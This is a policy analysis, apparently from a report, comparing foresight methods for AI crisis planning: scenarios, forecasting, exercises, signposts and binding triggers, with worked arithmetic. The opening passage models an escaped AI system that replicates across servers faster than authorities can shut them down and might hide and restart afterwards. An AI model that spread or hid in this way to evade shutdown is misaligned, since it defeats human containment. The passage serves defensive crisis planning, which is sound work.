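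Modeling one part of a crisis is more realistic. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped AI system occupies 10 servers, doubles that number every six hours, and can't be contained once it occupies more servers than the authorities can shut down simultaneously. If they can shut down 1,000, they have about 40 hours (6.6 doublings) to act. If the system doubles every hour, they have less than seven hours.

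Raising the limit to 2,000 servers gives the authorities only one more doubling, or about 15 per cent more time, whether the system spreads quickly or slowly. A government that needs two days to authorise a shutdown would therefore gain more by shortening that delay than by doubling the number of servers it can reach. Officials could draw that conclusion without agreeing on how fast the system would spread, but it assumes that the system doubles steadily and that the authorities can find every copy. If the system could hide on a few servers and start again after the shutdown, a faster decision wouldn't be enough.

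## How the cases compare on time, resources and output, and what short AI timelines change

Five people with no direct funding produced the capability pilot in one summer, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Seven states, a federal agency and RAND worked on the Colorado study for almost three years. The table compares both with the other cases.

| Case | Planning horizon | Turnaround | People and cost | Output | Decision served |
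|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures Toolkit, policy test with new scenarios | 10–20 years | Several weeks | 10–20 people; 95–220 hours in the core workshops | Scenarios and a tested policy | Whether to keep, change or drop a policy |
| Exercise Cygnus | Five years, from the risk assessment | 19 months from restart to report | Over 950 people; up to 2,850 person-days | 22 lessons | Changes to pandemic plans, but not to the strategy |
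| Colorado study | About 50 years | Almost 3 years | Cost unknown | Conditions in which plans fail; projects with triggers | Which water projects to start first |
| Dutch Delta Programme | 50–100 years | Just over 3 years for the second review | Cost of planning unknown | Pathways and regular reviews | Flood standards and the next measures to build |
| American forecasting tournament | Mostly under a year | First estimates within a week | 2,246 volunteers on the winning team; at most $337,000 in first-year payments | Probabilities | Choice of forecasting method; agencies adopted little |
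| Expert panel on AI | Months to decades | Monthly rounds | 44 minutes per expert per survey | Probabilities and dates | None documented |
| *AI 2027* | About 3 years | Unknown | Five authors, about 25 exercises, over 100 commenters | One dated story | None documented |
| First British AI scenarios | 7 years | 6 months for a summary, 2 years for the full report | Over 70 experts | Five scenarios | Departments' policy tests |
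| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 12–18 months | About 6 months to the report | 50 players; 100 person-hours | List of gaps | None documented |
| Capability pilot | No fixed date | One summer | Five people | Provisional ranking of 13 capabilities | None so far |

"None documented" means no public record links the work to a changed decision. Governments seldom publish such records, so some of these methods may have had more influence than the last column shows.

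### Patterns and exceptions

The methods differ fairly clearly in planning horizon, but the number of years matters less than how far credible estimates diverge by the end of the period. Forecasters did their most reliable work within a year, RAND's players faced crises 12 to 18 months away, scenario writers mostly looked 5 to 20 years ahead, and water planners looked 50 years or more. Nuclear programmes change slowly, so estimates can stay close together for decades, and the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones over 25 years. In AI, a system exceeded the expert panel's one-year forecast for a programming test within weeks. Estimates of AI progress diverge so fast that even a four-year study needs scenarios, although the Futures Toolkit recommends them only for five years or more.

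Extra people and time mostly widened what an exercise covered. Assuming eight-hour days, Cygnus took up to 22,800 person-hours, about 228 times what the players spent on Robot Insurgency. A dozen people around a table can notice that nobody has the power to shut down a data centre, but they are unlikely to discover that hospitals plan to discharge patients to care homes with no room for them. Cygnus revealed that problem by involving both sides. Despite its scale, Cygnus still relied on a mistaken central assumption, which a few sceptics could have questioned in an afternoon. Forecasting is the clearest case where quality doesn't depend on cost, since the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on one benchmark and a forecast can cost a few dollars.

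Much of the delay had little to do with the choice of method. The Government Office for Science released its first full AI scenario report about 15 months after the date printed on it. A government that wants faster foresight may gain more by deciding who approves a report than by choosing a shorter workshop.

Officials were most likely to use an output when the person who received it could act on it. The Delta Programme's flood standards became law, and General Eubank could assign staff to the 19 problems his own exercise found. The American prediction market was accurate but closed because no office would take responsibility for it. Having someone responsible for a method seems to be necessary for it to change a decision, but it isn't enough. The government commissioned Cygnus and accepted all 22 of its lessons, but still did not change the strategy.

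### The arithmetic of turnaround

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* during a study that lasts *T* months. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times during an 18-month study, a 32-fold rise that would take AI from 27-hour tasks to 864-hour tasks, or about five months of full-time work.

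| Length of study | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 35 times |

Small errors in the doubling time change these figures a lot. A 10 per cent change, slightly more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of METR's analysis, would turn the 32-fold rise into a 23-fold or 47-fold one. The pace may also slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and investors could stop funding that growth.

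AI handles shorter tasks in real work than on METR's benchmark. Naam estimates that it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, a thirtieth to a fortieth of what the benchmark trend implies. Even so, OpenAI's published figures show rapid change. Its agents did better in October on research tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long. Provided the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Even if that length only doubled every seven months, it would rise sixfold during an 18-month study.

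An 18-month scenario project on AI in 2030 that starts in December 2026 will deliver in June 2028, when more than a third of its planning horizon has passed. By then, AI may already have reached a level of capability that the writers chose as an extreme. The Government Office for Science explains its own revision by citing growth in task length, which amounts to a 180-fold rise in 23 months. The Office tries to keep its scenarios relevant for longer by describing outcomes in 2030, such as the tasks people still do better than AI, instead of particular models.

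Large scenario projects are still worth the time when a decision depends mainly on things that change slowly, such as tax law, how hospitals are organised or how courts assign liability. They are a poor way to decide which AI system to buy or restrict next year.

#### Why frequent revision gains value

If researchers gather their evidence at the start of a study, deliver after *T* months and begin the next study at once, officials always rely on evidence that is between *T* and 2*T* months old. With an 18-month study, the evidence can be three years old before it is replaced, and at the current rate task length would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A three-month study keeps the evidence no more than six months old, during which task length would grow about threefold.

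Quick rounds leave less time for review and dissent. GO-Science thanked more than 50 experts for helping with its summary for the 2023 summit, "often with unreasonable deadlines". Frequent revision can also lead governments to change policy in response to noise. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates, for example, moved by years within 2026. A government can avoid this by updating its evidence every quarter but changing its spending only when the new figures cross a preset threshold.

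Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They expect forecasting on short timelines to resemble quantitative finance, in which analysts combine many fast-moving signals and adjust the result by judgement. For AI, the signals would include spending on computing power, test results, hiring and how much AI companies use their own systems. They also propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Forecasts closer to 6 months are more useful, because 24 months spans almost seven doublings, or a hundredfold rise, and nobody can tell who forecast well until the two years are over.

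Such scores would help because a forecaster's reputation in other fields is a poor guide to how well they forecast AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

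### When a government can wait for a signpost

An adaptive plan postpones an expensive step until a signpost appears. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough:

*warning time > time to confirm the signpost + time to decide + time to act*

Warning time here is the interval between the signpost and the moment when the government needs the measure in place.

Suppose a finance ministry believes that AI able to complete 640-hour software projects, about four months' work, could endanger the country's payment systems. It plans to install backups once AI can complete 160-hour projects. Task length has to double twice to get from 160 to 640 hours, which takes 7.2 months at the current rate. The ministry needs ten months to confirm the result (two), get the minister's decision (two) and install the backups (six), so the backups arrive almost three months late. If task length doubled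 every seven months, the ministry would have 14 months and could finish four months early.

Signing a contract in advance would remove the need for a ministerial decision and cut the response to eight months, which is still too long. An earlier signpost would work. The length of project AI can handle doubles 2.8 times in ten months, so the ministry would have to begin when that length reached about 93 hours, roughly six months from now if the trend continues. Waiting until then would gain little, so the ministry may as well start buying now.

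The example assumes that everyone agrees on what AI can do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that one system with a time horizon of 12 hours had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress. Officials looking at the same result could reasonably disagree about whether the system had passed a 40-hour signpost. A ministry that most fears being late should begin when the upper end of the range reaches the signpost, and accept some false alarms.

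AI companies hold the data for some of the most useful signposts. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing any plan based on long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research, but outsiders can't measure that share. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR and similar organisations get access only when the companies allow it. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Without such a rule, a government that wants to use this signpost needs an agreement that gives its evaluators the figures.

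### RAND's advice on timing

Sarma and colleagues tie each area of policy to a different kind of evidence. For security, the evidence is mainly what AI models have been shown to be capable of. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so governments need to test models before release. Officials also have to judge whether practical obstacles would stop an attacker from using the capability.

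But a demonstration may leave no warning time. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing laboratory too early does much less harm than having none when a dangerous model appears. A government can use a demonstrated capability to decide when to restrict a system, but the staff, laboratories and legal powers have to be ready before then.

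For innovation, they advise governments to keep funding research, skills and computing infrastructure whatever their view of AI timelines, because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. This is sound advice for a research budget, but the data-centre ministry still has to decide how much to build, and that depends on the chance of rapid AI progress.

Labour policy can respond to job losses, wages and productivity as they appear in the statistics. But larger unemployment payments, places on retraining courses and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislation and administrative work, so governments must put them in place before they are needed. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual response assumes the disruption will also be gradual. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, there might be no comparable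 jobs to retrain people for.

### Whether triggers should bind

Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing a plan but warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers expected to remain hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues suggest this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

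This history is weak evidence against binding triggers, because no government had committed to act when AI passed a law exam. It shows only that little happens without such a commitment.

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, in which they name a dangerous capability in advance (the "if") and the safety measures they will take if a model acquires it (the "then"). This lets them decide who will act and how without predicting when the capability will emerge. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that states need to do the same, so that they know who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before AI crosses a capability threshold.

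The same paper also describes what can go wrong. Companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition can weaken a promise. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. In climate negotiations, disagreement over where a threshold lay has blocked joint action.

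A trigger should generally be more binding when a false alarm would cost less. Suppose two weeks of debate would allow £1 billion of damage if the danger is real, and restricting the AI system during that time would cost £50 million. An automatic restriction is worthwhile if more than 5 per cent of alarms are real. For a wider shutdown costing £600 million, more than 60 per cent would have to be real.

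A government can therefore bind itself to cheap, reversible steps and to a meeting of named ministers within, say, 48 hours of the trigger, and leave the expensive measures to their judgement. It should also decide in advance what happens if the ministers can't agree. Otherwise an argument about whether AI has crossed the threshold could use up the time that the trigger saved.

### How much weight to give short timelines

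Some prominent researchers now fear a catastrophe within months. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Even researchers who focus on extreme risks more commonly think such dangers are a few years away.

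The case for planning around early dates is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared early will have paid sooner than necessary for expertise and testing facilities that they could use anyway.

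Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against giving early dates too much weight. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot go to present problems or useful applications of AI. Premature rules can keep open models off the market, hamper defensive uses of AI and favour large companies that can afford to comply. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Officials may underestimate these losses because they are gradual and hard to see, and almost any precaution will seem justified if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

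An example with invented figures shows when each argument applies. Suppose £100 million of quick crisis measures would prevent £2 billion of losses if AGI arrives within three years, and £20 million if it doesn't. The same sum spent on a ten-year skills programme would bring £300 million of benefits, but only if AGI takes longer than three years. The crisis measures are the better choice if the chance of AGI within three years is above about 12 per cent.

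The next £100 million of crisis spending will probably achieve less. If it would prevent only £200 million of losses from early AGI, and still £20 million otherwise, the chance of early AGI has to be above 58 per cent to justify the spending. The argument from catastrophe therefore justifies the first, most effective measures even if early AGI is fairly unlikely, but not unlimited spending.

Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are useful on any timeline, such as expertise, testing and monitoring. This avoids much of the dispute over timelines, but they concede that many of these preparations would not be ready if AGI arrived within the next few years. A government that takes 2027 seriously as a possible date for AGI should prioritise measures it can finish in months, while continuing to fund slower programmes in case AGI takes longer.

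Zvi doubts that preparation would be enough. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Slowing AI development could provide that time but could also delay medical and economic benefits, so a government considering a slowdown has more reason to want good forecasts than one only writing a crisis plan.

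### One government, three tasks

An official choosing a method can work through five steps:

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the date by which the resulting measure must work.
2. Subtract the time needed to decide and act. What remains is the longest study the government can use.
3. Identify the finding that would change the decision. It might be a probability on the other side of a threshold, a future in which the plan fails, or a power that nobody holds.
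4. Choose the cheapest method that can produce this finding in time, after checking whether existing forecasts or scenarios would do.
5. Set a date or signpost for reopening the decision, and check that the signpost would give enough warning.

Suppose that in December 2026 a government has to submit a retraining budget in six weeks, write an AI crisis plan, and plan its power grid for the next 30 years. It could work on all three at once.

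| | Retraining budget | AI crisis plan | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Calculate how many job losses the budget can cover; collect forecasts | Name a lead department; check contacts and legal powers | Estimate the demand at which each main line becomes inadequate |
| Weeks 3–6 | Stress-test the budget in one day with existing scenarios; submit it with a reserve | Run the first two-hour exercises | Identify land and permits worth securing now |
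| Months 2–6 | Pay colleges to keep spare capacity; watch job data | Rate capabilities across many scenarios; fill the cheapest gaps; repeat the exercises | Agree on models, futures and measures of success |
| After 6 months | Review the reserve every quarter | Revise the plan at least twice a year | Finish the robustness analysis in 2–3 years; update demand forecasts every quarter |

#### The retraining budget

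Six weeks is too short for a full Delphi study and leaves little time to write new scenarios. In Britain, the ministry could start from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*. The report gives a raised target of training 10 million workers in AI by 2030 and lists more than a million courses delivered. But course numbers don't show how many people will lose their jobs or whether those who retrain find work.

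Suppose the ministry has £500 million, enough to retrain 100,000 people at £5,000 each. The useful forecast is the probability that more than 100,000 people will need retraining next year. Officials can get estimates from several AI systems and a few labour economists within days. If the estimates range from 10 to 50 per cent, more forecasting is unlikely to resolve the disagreement before the deadline.

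They can then test the budget against Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the British scenarios that together cover low, moderate and severe job losses. They should add a future in which AI is very capable but employers adopt it slowly, which the British set lacks. They might commit £350 million to courses useful in all four futures and hold back £150 million for more courses or income support. Income support matters because retraining won't help much if no comparable jobs exist.

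The reserve needs a signpost, such as a sharp rise in unemployment claims from office workers. Suppose the statistics appear two months late, the finance ministry takes a month to release the money and colleges take six months to hire teachers, for a total of nine months. If claims could exceed what the colleges can handle within six months of the signpost, the reserve will arrive too late. Paying colleges to keep teachers and rooms available might cut their part to two months and the whole response to five. That standby payment is part of what RAND wants governments to set up beforehand, so it belongs in this year's budget.

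#### The AI crisis plan

Work on the crisis plan can begin without a forecast, because the pilot steps that need the fewest resources, naming a lead department and checking its contacts, make sense at almost any credible probability of a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* cites a finding by the think tank Chatham House that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand.

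Exercises come next because they can reveal powers that officials lack in a single afternoon. The players should include the officials who would have to sign the orders. At least two groups should each play a different scenario, and one scenario should start before anyone knows there is a crisis, so that players have to consider detection and containment as well as damage. California has required incident reports from AI developers since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. An exercise could begin with an ambiguous report of this kind arriving late on a Friday.

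The capability assessment should follow the two exercises, because they can't cover the range of possible crises. Officials can give the raters the gaps they found, and the raters can judge which ones matter in many scenarios. Forecasts become useful when officials consider expensive capabilities, such as a system for shutting down data centres.

At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about threefold in six months, so the government should rerun the exercises at least twice a year and add new AI capabilities to the script each time. The list of who has which legal powers will change much more slowly.

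#### The power grid

The grid suits Robust Decision Making and adaptive pathways because power lines last for decades, engineers have trusted models of how electricity flows, and future demand depends on AI, electric cars, heating and the climate. Lempert recommends using several models and developing solutions together with the people they affect. In the Colorado study, the states still disagreed about who should give up water, so the government should negotiate who pays for new lines while the analysts work, instead of expecting the simulations to settle it.

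A full analysis will take two or three years, but a rough calculation can show which decisions must be made sooner. Suppose the lines into one region can supply data centres with 4 gigawatts, demand is now 2 gigawatts and a new line takes eight years to build. If demand grows by 8 per cent a year, it will reach 4 gigawatts in about nine years, so the government has about one year to decide whether to build the line.

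If demand grows by 25 per cent a year, it will reach 4 gigawatts in just over three years, and the government should have started the line almost five years ago. Signposts cannot make up for that late start, so the region would need a stopgap, such as contracts that require data centres to cut their use at peak times or supply some of their own power.

The first six weeks should therefore go into finding places like this and securing land and permits where a line is likely to be useful in most futures. The government can then use the full analysis to decide which lines to build and in what order. Quarterly forecasts of AI demand would mainly affect the connection contracts and the construction schedule, both of which the government can adjust. It should favour routes that electric cars and heat pumps will also need, because those lines would still be useful if the data centres were never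 built.
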